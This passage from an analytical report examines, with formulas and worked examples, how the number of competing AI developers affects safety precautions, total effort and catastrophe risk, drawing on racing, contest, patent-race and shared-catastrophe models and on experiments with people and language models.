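At µ = 1, adding teams raises the risk regardless of what the teams know. At µ = 6, teams that know nothing stay fully safe until a thirteenth team joins, while teams that know everything become less safe with each added team. If each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1 percent to 0.5 percent.

Every team in the larger field is at least as reckless as it would be with one rival. With two teams, those below a capability of 1.5 cut corners, and with five, those below 3 do. But a disaster requires a corner-cutter to win, which can happen only if every team is below the threshold. That happens 6.3 percent of the time with two teams (a quarter, squared) and 3.1 percent with five (a half, to the fifth power). The winner is then the best of the weak teams, and the best of five is usually closer to the threshold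 than the better of two, so the average chance of disaster in those races is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. Multiplying that chance by how often such races occur gives the risks in the table.

Five teams are more dangerous than two when µ is below about 3.8, and safer when it is above. At that value, the risk is about 5 percent in both cases.

The benefit also disappears if too many teams join. At µ = 6, the risk is lowest with five teams. With nine it is almost back to the two-team level, and with ten it is 3.8 percent, nearly double that level. T keeps rising as teams are added and reaches µ at eleven teams. From that point on, no team is strong enough to take full precautions. The formula therefore supports a moderately larger field under some conditions, but it never supports adding teams without limit.

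Nobody has measured µ for AI. As a rough guide, the nine developers in the June 2026 ranking were spread over about 11 months. If full precautions would delay a developer by that long, µ is near 1 and extra teams add danger. If the delay would be less than two months, µ is 6 or more. The reversal therefore requires the delay from precautions to be short compared with the spread between teams.

The reversal also requires that teams not know one another's capabilities, and AI companies lack this knowledge mainly about models their rivals haven't released. Despite the reversal, Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge. They thought splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the separated teams could somehow forget what they knew of each other's capabilities.

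People who cite the model often leave out the case in which extra teams reduce the danger. The abstract mentions only that extra teams "can increase the danger", and the exception appears near the end, with its explanation in a footnote. The online reference page *Racing Dynamics* reports that more teams mean more danger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) lists more competitors among the things that make a race more dangerous. That is correct for the version of the model it uses, in which every team's capability is known, but a reader could easily assume it holds for the whole model.

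### What the results depend on

Teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety once. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a longer race in which each team responds to the others by cutting its precautions slightly, until they all reach the same equilibrium. But a team that chooses repeatedly can also reward a rival's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh have modelled two firms that keep deciding how fast to advance, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises their results. The firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. Secrecy is therefore harmful in their model, whereas the race in the 2013 model is safest when teams are ignorant of capabilities.

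*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also qualifies the 2013 result. Teams that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they discover they are far apart, or cut corners on safety if they discover they are close. Since a larger field usually has a smaller gap between the leading teams, it makes them more likely to discover they are close.

The formula also assumes that enmity is equal between all teams. If enmities vary but every team has the same average enmity towards its rivals, and no team knows any team's capability, that average replaces e in the formula. Suppose two countries have two companies each, and each company's enmity is 0.2 towards its compatriot and 0.8 towards the two foreigners. The average is 0.6, and at µ = 1 the risk is 58 percent. With only one company in each country, enmity would be 0.8 and the risk 38 percent. Adding a fairly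 friendly compatriot on each side still makes the race more dangerous, because average enmity falls by only a quarter while the number of teams doubles.

Companies can also change their enmity by agreement. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which companies pledge part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. Losing is then less bad for a company, which lowers its effective enmity. At µ = 2 and e = 0.5, their formulas imply that two companies would both gain by pledging everything if they considered the donations at most 42 percent as bad as a disaster. With five companies the limit is 67 percent, so they would sign even if they considered the donations worse than a rival's victory. Adding companies makes the race more dangerous and gives each company more to gain from a pact. But the pledge takes effect only once every competitor has signed, which requires more signatures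 when there are more companies.

The model also has a single winner, and any lead is enough to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines how decisive a race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves a competitor's chance of winning. Under most of the conditions in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones. If second place in AI still brings in customers and revenue, teams have less reason to cut safety than the 2013 formulas imply, however many teams there are.

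The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster matters more to the reversal. The larger field was safer because its reckless teams usually lost. Suppose instead that every team releases its system, that each can cause a disaster by itself, and that teams take the same precautions as before. At µ = 6, with each team knowing only its own capability, the chance of at least one disaster is 23 percent with two teams and 76 percent with five. Teams might well choose different precautions if they knew that losers could also cause disasters, but the reason the larger field was safer would no longer apply.

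Finally, the model gives every team the same range of capabilities no matter how many teams there are, as if each new team brought its own researchers and chips. If the teams share a fixed supply of both, µ shrinks as teams are added. For example, two teams with µ = 6 might become five with µ = 2.4, which raises the risk from 2.1 percent to 33 percent when each team knows only its own capability.

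The gap between the top two teams shrinks as teams are added because the model puts a ceiling on capability, and more teams end up close to it. Under an exponential distribution, in which very capable teams are rare but there is no ceiling, the average gap at the top is the same for any number of teams. If everyone's capability is known, the risk then doesn't depend on the number of teams either. With an average gap of 0.33 and e = 0.5, it is 48 percent for two teams and for twenty. The claim that adding teams narrows the lead therefore depends partly on the model's assumption about how talent and computing power are distributed.

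### Races among developers that imitate success

Armstrong's teams calculate their best choice, whereas the developers in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) copy whoever is doing well. In the simulations, developers from a population of 100 meet in races of many rounds. Some always follow safety rules, some never do, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move. A developer that ignores the rules avoids a cost in each round and moves v times as fast, but it has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains.

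In a short race for a big prize, developers are better off if all of them are safe than if none are, provided p is above 1 − 1/v, which is 0.33 at v = 1.5. But with two developers per race, imitation leads them to safety only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v), which is 0.78 at the same v. Between these thresholds, developers come to behave unsafely, even though they would all be better off if they were all safe.

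With N developers per race the lower threshold stays at 0.33, but the upper one becomes:

1 − 1/(N × H × v), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

Han and colleagues found that developers racing in threes learn to be safe only if the chance of a setback is above about 88 percent. The threshold is 94 percent for five developers and 97 percent for nine. If the chance of a setback is 85 percent, developers who race in pairs learn to be safe, but those who race in threes learn to be unsafe. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one developer that ignores the rules and wins. Safe developers get the prize only when everyone in the race is safe. The thresholds were the same when a setback also hurt the safe developers.

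This is the clearest theoretical case in which group size alone makes developers less safe. However, it leaves out differences in capability, so an unsafe developer always beats a safe one. It therefore excludes the careful teams that Armstrong's reversal depended on, which were capable enough to win anyway.

Long races differ in that income along the way matters more than the final prize. Developers split a fixed income each round, but each pays the full cost of its own precautions. With an income of 6, a cost of 1 and no chance of being caught, universal safety beats universal recklessness for two developers if p is above 0.33, and for five only if p is above 0.83. By this measure, adding developers makes precautions less worthwhile for the group because each developer has less income to pay for them. This effect weakens or disappears if a newcomer enlarges the market for AI instead of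 dividing it.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, kept the races between two developers but changed who raced whom. Unsafe behaviour was almost the same whether developers could race anyone in the population or only their four or eight neighbours on a grid. It fell markedly, in both short and long races, only when connections were very uneven, with a few developers competing with many others and most competing with few. In these simulations, how rivalries were distributed mattered more than how many each developer had. But because every race was between two developers, the mechanism that Han and colleagues found in larger groups could not occur.

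### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar race with people recruited online, who were matched in pairs and each played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, but the winner could lose everything, with a probability that rose with their share of Unsafe choices. The researchers set the maximum probability of this loss at 10, 60 or 90 percent.

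Both preregistered hypotheses failed. People chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum was 60 or 90 percent, and their general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices. The findings that gave the paper its title came from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. When both had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter.

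The evidence for an effect of falling behind is weaker than the evidence for imitation. The effect of falling behind was barely statistically significant, and only after the researchers added each player's first move to the analysis. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly reversed. The effect of the rival's last move held up in every version of the analysis, but the researchers warn against treating even that as proof of cause, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

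Every race had two players, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about group size, but its main finding could still matter in larger groups. Participants chose Unsafe in about 56 percent of the first five rounds. If each of four rivals did so independently at that rate, at least one would play Unsafe in 96 percent of rounds, although the average rival would be no more reckless than before. As with threats, the effect of adding rivals depends on how players respond to the group. A player who responds to the worst behaviour would cut corners far more often than in a pair, but one who responds to the average would not.

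### Language models in races of three to five

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) did vary the group size in *Humans Are More Diverse*, using language models in place of people. They ran 180 races among three, four or five companies, with the same steps, prize and setback rule as Fernández Domingos and Han. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, each played against copies of itself, with ten races for every combination of model, group size and maximum setback risk. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices. Its two-company figures are averages from a separate set of runs.

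| Model | 2 companies | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 14% | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 55% | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as companies joined. From three companies to five, both peaked at four, and GPT-5.4-nano varied by about three percentage points. The largest jump in the table is GPT-5.4-nano's rise from 55 percent with two companies to 84 percent with three. That comparison is the least reliable in the experiment because Pham and colleagues had no two-company races that matched the larger ones.

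They conclude that they can't isolate an effect of group size, because adding a company also lengthened the prompt and changed the payoffs. If everyone played Safe, each of three companies earned 0.33 units a round, each of four earned nothing and each of five lost 0.2. Breaking away from a tie also gained a company more in larger groups, since its share of the prize rose from a third to the whole with three companies and from a fifth to the whole with five. The rules therefore gave companies in larger groups a stronger reason to play Unsafe, which makes the lack of a steady rise in Unsafe play more surprising.

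With no instruction about its attitude to risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent of the time when last. This pattern could make larger groups more reckless, because a greater share of companies is behind in a larger field. The total number of unsafe choices would then rise even if no company reacted to the number of rivals itself. GPT-5.4-nano showed almost no such pattern.

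The players may also not have understood the game well. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Wording also affected choices. A sentence describing the company's executive as very cautious or very bold about risk moved GPT-5.4-nano's rate of Unsafe choices by 98 percentage points, about thirty times the effect of going from three companies to four.

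A cleaner test would start with matched two-company races and increase the income shared each round in proportion to the number of companies. At two units per company, each company in a group that always played Safe would earn one unit per round, regardless of the group's size, so a rise in Unsafe choices could no longer be due to companies being too poor to afford precautions.

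## Effort per developer and effort in total

A developer in a crowded field has a smaller chance of winning, which is a reason to put less effort into the race. The field's total effort may still be higher because more developers are contributing. The claims that competition reduces effort and that it increases effort can therefore both be true, if the first refers to each developer and the second to all of them together.

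### A contest for a fixed prize

In a contest, each participant spends effort, and its chance of winning rises with its share of the total effort. In the version that the economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980, the chance of winning equals that share, and losers don't get their effort back. If developers spend 100 units in total, one that spends 30 has a 30 percent chance of winning.

Let V be the value of the prize, x a developer's own effort and R the combined effort of its rivals. The developer's expected gain is Vx/(x + R) − x. One more unit of effort raises its chance of winning by R/(x + R)², so it stops adding effort when VR/(x + R)² equals 1. If n identical developers all reason this way, R is (n − 1)x, which gives:

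Effort per developer = (n − 1)V/n²

Total effort = (n − 1)V/n

| Developers | Effort of each | Total effort | Expected gain of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25V | 0.5V | 0.25V |
| 5 | 0.16V | 0.8V | 0.04V |
| 10 | 0.09V | 0.9V | 0.01V |

Going from two developers to five cuts each one's effort by 36 percent and raises total effort by 60 percent. Each newcomer adds less to the total than the one before. A sixth developer puts in about 0.14V of effort, but the other five respond by reducing theirs, which offsets about three-quarters of the sixth's effort.

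In Richardson's terms, the reaction coefficient k is negative in a contest with more than two developers. With five developers, a small increase in rivals' effort leads a developer to cut its own by about 0.38 units for every unit they add. Total effort never exceeds V, so the contest cannot run away as long as V stays fixed.

V might not stay fixed, because a strong newcomer can persuade everyone that the prize is larger than they thought. If the field grows from two developers to five and their estimate of the prize rises by 56 percent, each spends as much as before. If the estimate rises by more than that, both effort per developer and total effort increase.

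The formulas also assume that all firms choose at once. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) examines firms that see what earlier firms have invested before they choose. Total investment is then higher, and the early firms invest the most. With three firms moving one after another, the total is 0.79V, compared with 0.67V if they choose at once. Publicly announced data centres may raise total investment in a similar way.

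### Why patent-race models disagree

Models of patent races add timing to the contest. In Loury's *Market Structure And Innovation* (1979), each firm pays up front for research that gives it a certain chance of making the discovery each year. The first firm to succeed takes the prize. As rivals join, each firm invests less because another firm is more likely to make the discovery first and leave its investment worthless. The discovery still arrives sooner, since the newcomers add more research than the other firms cut. If firms don't mind waiting for the prize, this race is equivalent to Tullock's contest.

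Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, a reformulation of Loury's model under the same title, changed only how firms pay. Each firm now pays a fixed fee to enter and a running cost that stops as soon as any firm succeeds. With this change, each firm spends at a higher rate when it has more rivals, and the discovery again arrives sooner.

The reason is that a firm gives up its prospects in a continuing race when it makes the discovery today. Those prospects are worse when there are more rivals, so the firm has more to gain from finishing quickly.

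A worked example shows how much the models differ. Suppose a firm must spend four times as much to double its yearly chance of discovery, firms are patient, entry is free, and two firms would take two years on average to make the discovery.

| | 2 firms | 5 firms | 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying up front: each firm's bill | 0.125V | 0.08V | 0.045V |
| Paying up front: average wait | 24 months | 12 months | 8 months |
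| Paying as the race runs: each firm's rate of spending (two firms = 1) | 1 | 1.78 | 2.02 |
| Paying as the race runs: each firm's expected bill | 0.167V | 0.089V | 0.047V |
| Paying as the race runs: average wait | 24 months | 7 months | 3 months |

If firms pay as the race runs, staying in a two-firm race is worth V/3 to each firm, so winning immediately adds only 2V/3. In a five-firm race, staying in is worth V/9 and winning adds 8V/9, so each firm spends 78 percent faster than it would in a two-firm race. But it spends for less than a third as long, so its expected total spending falls by almost half. In this example, the two models' predictions differ on how fast each firm spends but match on its expected total spending.

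Both models also imply that each firm spends more than would be best for the group, because it ignores how its spending reduces the others' chances. In both, each firm's luck is independent of its rivals'. This exaggerates how much a larger field speeds things up, because laboratories that try the same idea will mostly succeed or fail together.

### Which costs fit AI

Companies commit money to data centres years before they know who will be ahead when the buildings open. This resembles Loury's up-front payment, and it suggests that each developer should build less as rivals multiply. But a data centre is a safer purchase than the research in Loury's model, because the owner can still use the chips to serve customers, or rent them out, if a rival reaches a milestone first.

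Spending on research computing and salaries looks more like Lee and Wilde's running cost, since a company can change it from month to month. But in their model, a rival's success ends everyone's spending, and no AI release has done that, not even DeepSeek's R1. The model fits better if each new capability is a separate race and developers move their researchers to the next race when one ends.

AI may therefore combine the two patterns. A newcomer could lead each developer to buy computing power more cautiously while using what it already has more intensively, but nobody has measured either effect.

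*A differential game analysis of R&D in oligopoly with differentiated goods* (2019) models firms that sell competing products and invest in research continuously, with research eventually settling at a steady level. With more firms, each firm's steady level of research is lower but the industry's total is higher, as in Loury's model. Continuous spending therefore does not always produce Lee and Wilde's result. Developers that earn money from AI during the race may behave more like these firms than like competitors for a single prize.

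### When laggards give up

The formulas so far treat every developer as equally capable. Suppose instead that existing developers each pay 1 for a unit of progress and a newcomer pays more. In Tullock's contest, a newcomer facing two established developers spends nothing if its cost is 2 or higher. With five established developers the limit is 1.25, and with nine it is 1.125, so the more developers there are, the closer a newcomer must come to matching their efficiency before it spends anything. A newcomer with a cost of 1.5 that joins two developers raises total effort from 0.5V to 0.57V, while an equally efficient newcomer would raise it to 0.67V.

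Being behind can discourage a firm even when its costs are the same as its rival's. This cannot happen in Loury's model or Lee and Wilde's, because past research does not affect a firm's current chance of success, so no firm ever pulls ahead. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues modeled firms that accumulate experience. In their simplest case, research loses money at first, the prize can support one firm but not two, and a firm that stops cannot return. If both firms stay in, the leader is the first to reach the point where continuing pays even against a rival. It will not leave after that, so the follower has to drop out. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower drops out at the start, however small the other's lead.

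This extreme result disappears if the follower can leapfrog the leader. For example, research may have several stages, and the follower may get lucky and finish the first stage before the leader. Firms may also learn of each other's progress only after a delay, so a follower can overtake the leader before the leader responds. In these cases, firms compete hard while they are nearly level, and when one gets far enough ahead, the others drop out.

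In *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?*, a survey of this research, Gilbert concludes that new competitors should have no effect on the leader's pace if they start far enough behind. He compares the leader to a sailing boat that blocks its rivals' wind, and so can stay in front without putting up more sail.

Gilbert also describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which the opposite happens. Doraszelski let a firm's chance of discovery depend on both its accumulated knowledge and its current spending. A leader with a large stock of knowledge can spend less, and a follower may spend more than the leader to catch up. If each addition to knowledge matters less than the one before, the follower always spends more. A leader may also have less to gain from the next invention because it would replace a product that already earns money. In Jennifer Reinganum's model of a sequence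 of inventions, each of which makes the previous one obsolete, the leader therefore invests less than any challenger.

According to *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026), extra research by a leading firm makes a trailing firm's research less effective if patents are strong and little knowledge leaks out, but more effective if knowledge spreads through imitation, reverse engineering or staff who change jobs.

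AI developers have shown little sign of giving up. Even those near the bottom of the June 2026 ranking were still releasing models. First place has passed from one company to another several times, so developers that are behind have some reason to hope they can take the lead.

A developer can profit without being in the lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms earn profits throughout the race, and each earns more as its own capability grows. Development has no direct cost in the model, and a firm that has fallen behind keeps racing at full speed even when the leader pauses. Governments can also keep a laggard in the race by subsidising it as a national champion. Discouragement from falling behind therefore describes small companies with no revenue better than it describes a laboratory inside a profitable company or one with state backing.

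### What people do in laboratory contests

All of these results assume that participants calculate well. In *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests* (2014), Lim, Matros and Turocy tested this by varying the number of contestants while keeping the prize the same. They ran nine sessions at a laboratory in Pittsburgh, three for each group size, with 12 to 22 people per session. Each session had ten rounds, and they reshuffled the groups every round. Each person received 1,200 tokens and could spend any number of them for a chance at a prize of 1,000. The researchers paid participants for one randomly chosen round, at a dollar per 100 tokens.

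| Group size | Predicted spending per person | Actual spending per person | Predicted total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 331 | 500 | 662 |
| 4 | 188 | 300 | 750 | 1,200 |
| 9 | 99 | 326 | 889 | 2,935 |

People spent too much in groups of every size. Spending per person should have fallen by 60 percent between the smallest groups and the largest, but it hardly changed, so groups of nine spent $29.35 on average for a prize worth $10. The average member paid 326 tokens for a one-in-nine chance at 1,000 tokens, a chance worth 111. Given what the others spent, a member of such a group would have profited most by spending nothing.

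Lim and colleagues attribute most of this to mistakes. Someone who picked a number of tokens at random would spend 600 on average, whatever the size of the group. Mistakes therefore move average spending towards 600, and they move it most where the best choice is close to zero. People also learned less in larger groups. When they changed their spending between rounds, they moved towards the more profitable choice 65 percent of the time in pairs, but only 49 percent of the time, no better than chance, in groups of nine.

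Larger groups had more members who spent almost nothing and also more who spent heavily, which the averages don't show. A crowded AI race with the same pattern would have several companies competing in name only and a few spending far more than their chances of winning justified.

Contest experiments often find overspending, but they less often find that group size has no effect. Lim and colleagues list three earlier studies in which individual spending generally fell as groups grew. Those studies differed in design. In one, people stated in advance what they would spend in six different situations, and in another they could choose to stay out. *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments* (List, Van Soest and colleagues, 2014) found that theory explained behaviour fairly well in both a laboratory and a field experiment.

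The result for groups of nine also rests on only three sessions, whose averages ranged from 251 to 380 tokens. The participants risked money the researchers had just given them, while an AI company has to persuade investors to keep funding it. The experiment is good evidence that a group can collectively spend more than a prize is worth, but weaker evidence that nine companies would do so for years.

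### Effort and the two dangers

Total effort matters most for how soon dangerous capabilities arrive, and therefore how long safety researchers have to prepare. In every model above, if the prize is fixed and developers are equal, total effort rises with the number of developers. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, it rose much faster than predicted. The increase is small when the newcomers are weak or there are already many developers.

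The strain on a developer's precautions depends on its own effort rather than the total, because people and computing power that go into speed are not available for testing. The evidence is divided on how that effort changes as the number of developers grows. Effort per developer falls in Tullock's and Loury's models, rises in Lee and Wilde's if effort means the rate of spending, and stayed about level in the laboratory.

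More rivals can make precautions harder to afford even when each developer spends less on the race. In Tullock's contest, a developer with four rivals spends 36 percent less than a developer with one, but its expected gain is 84 percent lower, at 0.04V instead of 0.25V. If thorough safety testing cost 0.05V, a developer with one rival could pay for it and still expect to gain 0.20V, while a developer with four rivals would expect to lose 0.01V.

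## A shared catastrophe and a limited pool of resources

Contest models treat precautions only as a drawback, because nothing in them can go badly wrong. Several economists have since added a shared catastrophe, which harms every developer no matter which one causes it. In these models, the prospect of catastrophe restrains developers less than it should, and often even less as more of them join.

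### One pool, two uses

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, so precautions slow it down, as in Armstrong's model.

When the same pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms still race even though the expected value is negative.

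Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. Above the critical number of firms, however, it makes AGI more dangerous.

### An illustration in numbers

A much simpler model, made up for this report as an illustration, produces the same patterns. Each of n equal firms puts a fraction f of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of all firms' total speed, and if it wins, its AGI causes a disaster with probability f. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others. If there is a disaster, every firm loses D.

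If one firm raises its speed by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε(n − 1)/(n²f), and a win is safe with probability 1 − f. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. That disaster would take away a prize worth 1 and add a loss of D. The firm stops adding speed when the gain equals the cost:

(1 − f)(n − 1)/(n²f) = (1 + D)/n

f = 1/(1 + (1 + D)n/(n − 1))

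The table uses D = 1, so that a disaster is as bad for each firm as a safe win is good.

| Firms | Share put into speed, and chance of disaster | Each firm's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |
| 9 | 31% | −0.23 |

A firm with no rivals would put almost everything into safety, because it wins no matter how slowly it moves. The first rival therefore raises the risk from almost nothing to 20 percent. All later rivals combined can add at most 13 points, because the risk never exceeds 33 percent.

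Suppose the two firms have 50 units of resources each. Together they put 20 of their 100 units into speed. If five firms share the same 100 units, 29 go into speed. If three newcomers bring 50 units each instead, the pool grows to 250 units and 71 go into speed. The chance that AGI ends in disaster is 29 percent in both five-firm cases, but the race is two and a half times as fast when the newcomers bring their own resources.

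The two cases come out equally risky only because the illustration ties risk to the share of its resources that a firm spends on safety. The absolute amount may matter more. Each firm in the original pair spends 40 units on safety. With five firms, each spends 14 if they share the original pool and 36 if each has 50 units of its own. If a safety programme needs a minimum size to work at all, splitting a fixed pool among more firms could be worse than adding newcomers with their own money.

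### Racing at a loss

With four or more firms in the table, every firm expects to lose from the race, and all would be better off if nobody built AGI. But leaving the race doesn't help a firm. If one of five firms quits, the race among the other four still carries a 27 percent risk of catastrophe, so the firm that quit expects to lose 0.27 instead of 0.14. Dziuda gives the same reason in UChicago Harris's account of the paper, saying that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

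In the illustration, the expected gain reaches zero at 2 + 1/D firms. This threshold is twelve firms if a disaster is a tenth as bad as a win is good, three if they are equal, and just over two if the disaster is ten times as bad. People who fear extinction should therefore expect almost any race to have more firms than this critical number.

In the illustration, firms can always make AGI safe enough that winning is worthwhile in itself, and their average payoff is negative because rivals may win and cause a disaster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a more severe result, that firms race even when reaching AGI itself has a negative expected payoff. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, whoever wins causes a disaster 60 percent of the time, and a disaster reduces every firm's payoff by 2. Winning is then worth 0.4 − 1.2, or −0.8, and losing is worth −1.2. A firm would rather win than lose, though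 it would most prefer that nobody won.

This could explain why some AI executives warn about catastrophe while spending billions to move faster. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms may sincerely want regulation, because rules that bind everyone relieve the pressure to give up safety. But an executive who trusts his own company more than its rivals would behave the same way, so the warnings are not evidence for the model in particular.

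### Why extra money can help or hurt

The illustration reproduces the reversal in the effect of resources if we assume that firms care less about gains and losses the further off they are, and that firms with more resources finish sooner.

When all firms are very poor, none is likely to finish soon and rivals hardly matter. At D = 1, each firm then puts 25 percent into speed, whether it has one rival or eight. As firms get richer, the risk falls towards 20 percent with two firms, stays at 25 percent with three, and rises towards 29 percent with five.

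In a race between two firms, both expect to gain, so impatience makes them hurry, and extra resources relieve that impatience. With five firms, all expect to lose, and impatience slows them down because a loss counts for less the longer they can put it off. More resources weaken this effect by bringing the end of the race closer.

### A loss that cancels out

In the illustration, a worse disaster makes firms more careful. Raising D from 1 to 10 cuts the risk with two firms from 20 percent to 4 percent. But Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of a shared disaster can have no effect on the decision to go first.

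He considers two developers, each of which could deploy AGI now. Let V be its value, s the chance that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it and D each side's loss in a disaster. If the winner takes everything, the two choices are worth:

Going first = sV − (1 − s)D − I

Going second = −(1 − s)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. A developer goes first whenever V is above I/s. Deployment has a positive expected value only if V is above (I + (1 − s)D)/s. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

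With s = 0.5, I = 10 and D = 200, the region runs from V = 20 to V = 220. At V = 100, going first is worth −60 and going second −100, so the developer deploys even though it expects to lose. Doubling D to 400 raises the upper end of the region to 420 but leaves the lower end at 20. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that holds back survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

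Much depends on what happens if a developer holds back. Tan assumes that its rival then deploys an equally dangerous system. He notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who studied the choice before a race begins, found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also differ from Tan in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, the risk of a shared disaster eventually makes firms stop if each can see immediately when the other stops.

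In the illustration, unlike in Tan's model, firms choose how carefully to build. That choice changes the chance of disaster, so D still affects their decisions. In Tan's comparison, the only choice is who deploys, and both systems are equally likely to fail. A shared loss can therefore cancel out of the decision about who goes first but still affect how much testing each developer does.

### Tan's argument with more than two developers

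Tan says that the cancellation holds for any number of players, because D appears in every player's payoff and cancels between every pair. He doesn't prove this and leaves the formal treatment to later work. He is right if another developer is certain to deploy. In that case one rival is enough to remove the deterrent, so adding more changes nothing, and the lower end of the region stays at I/s whether there are two developers or twenty.

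The number matters once rivals might hold back. Suppose a developer can deploy before anyone else, and that if it waits, each rival independently has a 30 percent chance of deploying. The developer now goes first only if V is above:

(I + (1 − s)D × chance that no rival deploys)/s

With the same figures as before, the threshold is 160 with one rival, 68 with four and 32 with eight. Tan built his argument for two players, but under this assumption the loss comes much closer to cancelling out when there are many. A lone rival may well wait too, so restraint has a good chance of preventing the disaster, whereas at least one of eight rivals will probably go ahead. The effect is smaller if rivals tend to hold back together, for example because they all read the same alarming test results.

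Developers may also think that they are safer than their rivals. Going first then gains them an extra D × (own safety − rival's safety), which Tan calls the saviour premium. If a developer puts its own chance of safety at 60 percent and its rival's at 50 percent, the premium is 20 at D = 200. That exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so the developer would go first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Because the premium grows with D, a worse potential disaster speeds up the race in this case. In a larger field, a developer is probably more likely to distrust at least one rival and so to have this motive for going first.

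Tan proposes two remedies, both of which become harder to carry out with more developers. One is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. For two developers the right deposit is 2D, because each loses D in a disaster. The same algebra gives 5D for five developers. Tan concedes that nobody could post even 2D if D is global ruin, though smaller deposits would still help.

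The other remedy is sharing the prize. If the loser gets half, two developers have no reason to hurry. With five developers, the four losers split that half and get an eighth each, so going first is worthwhile again once V exceeds about 53. To remove the motive completely, the losers would have to get four-fifths of the prize between them.

### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

A developer may hurry because it wants its gains soon, because its rivals bear part of the danger it creates, or because it wants to beat them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan calculates how much each motive would contribute in one scenario.

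The scenario starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its own chips to use for research on more capable AI. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. Waiting has value because safety research accumulates in the meantime.

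Gan asks how large a cut in accumulated risk a lab would demand before accepting one more month of delay. For n labs, the answer is:

nr + c(n − 1)w

Here r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), c is the strength of the contest (0.075), and w is the prize's share of the labs' total possible gains (a half for three labs). If a common rule slowed every lab equally, the labs would accept a month's delay in return for a cut in accumulated risk of only 0.25 points. The table shows the cut they require when they race, in points per month of delay.

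| Labs | Discounting | Harm to others | Contest | Total | Chips used for research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 81% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 95% | 81% |

Having more labs strengthens two of the three motives, because each lab bears a smaller fraction of the danger it adds and has more rivals to take the prize from. The last two rows have the same values in their final columns because safety work always gets 5 percent of the chips, which limits research to 95 percent.

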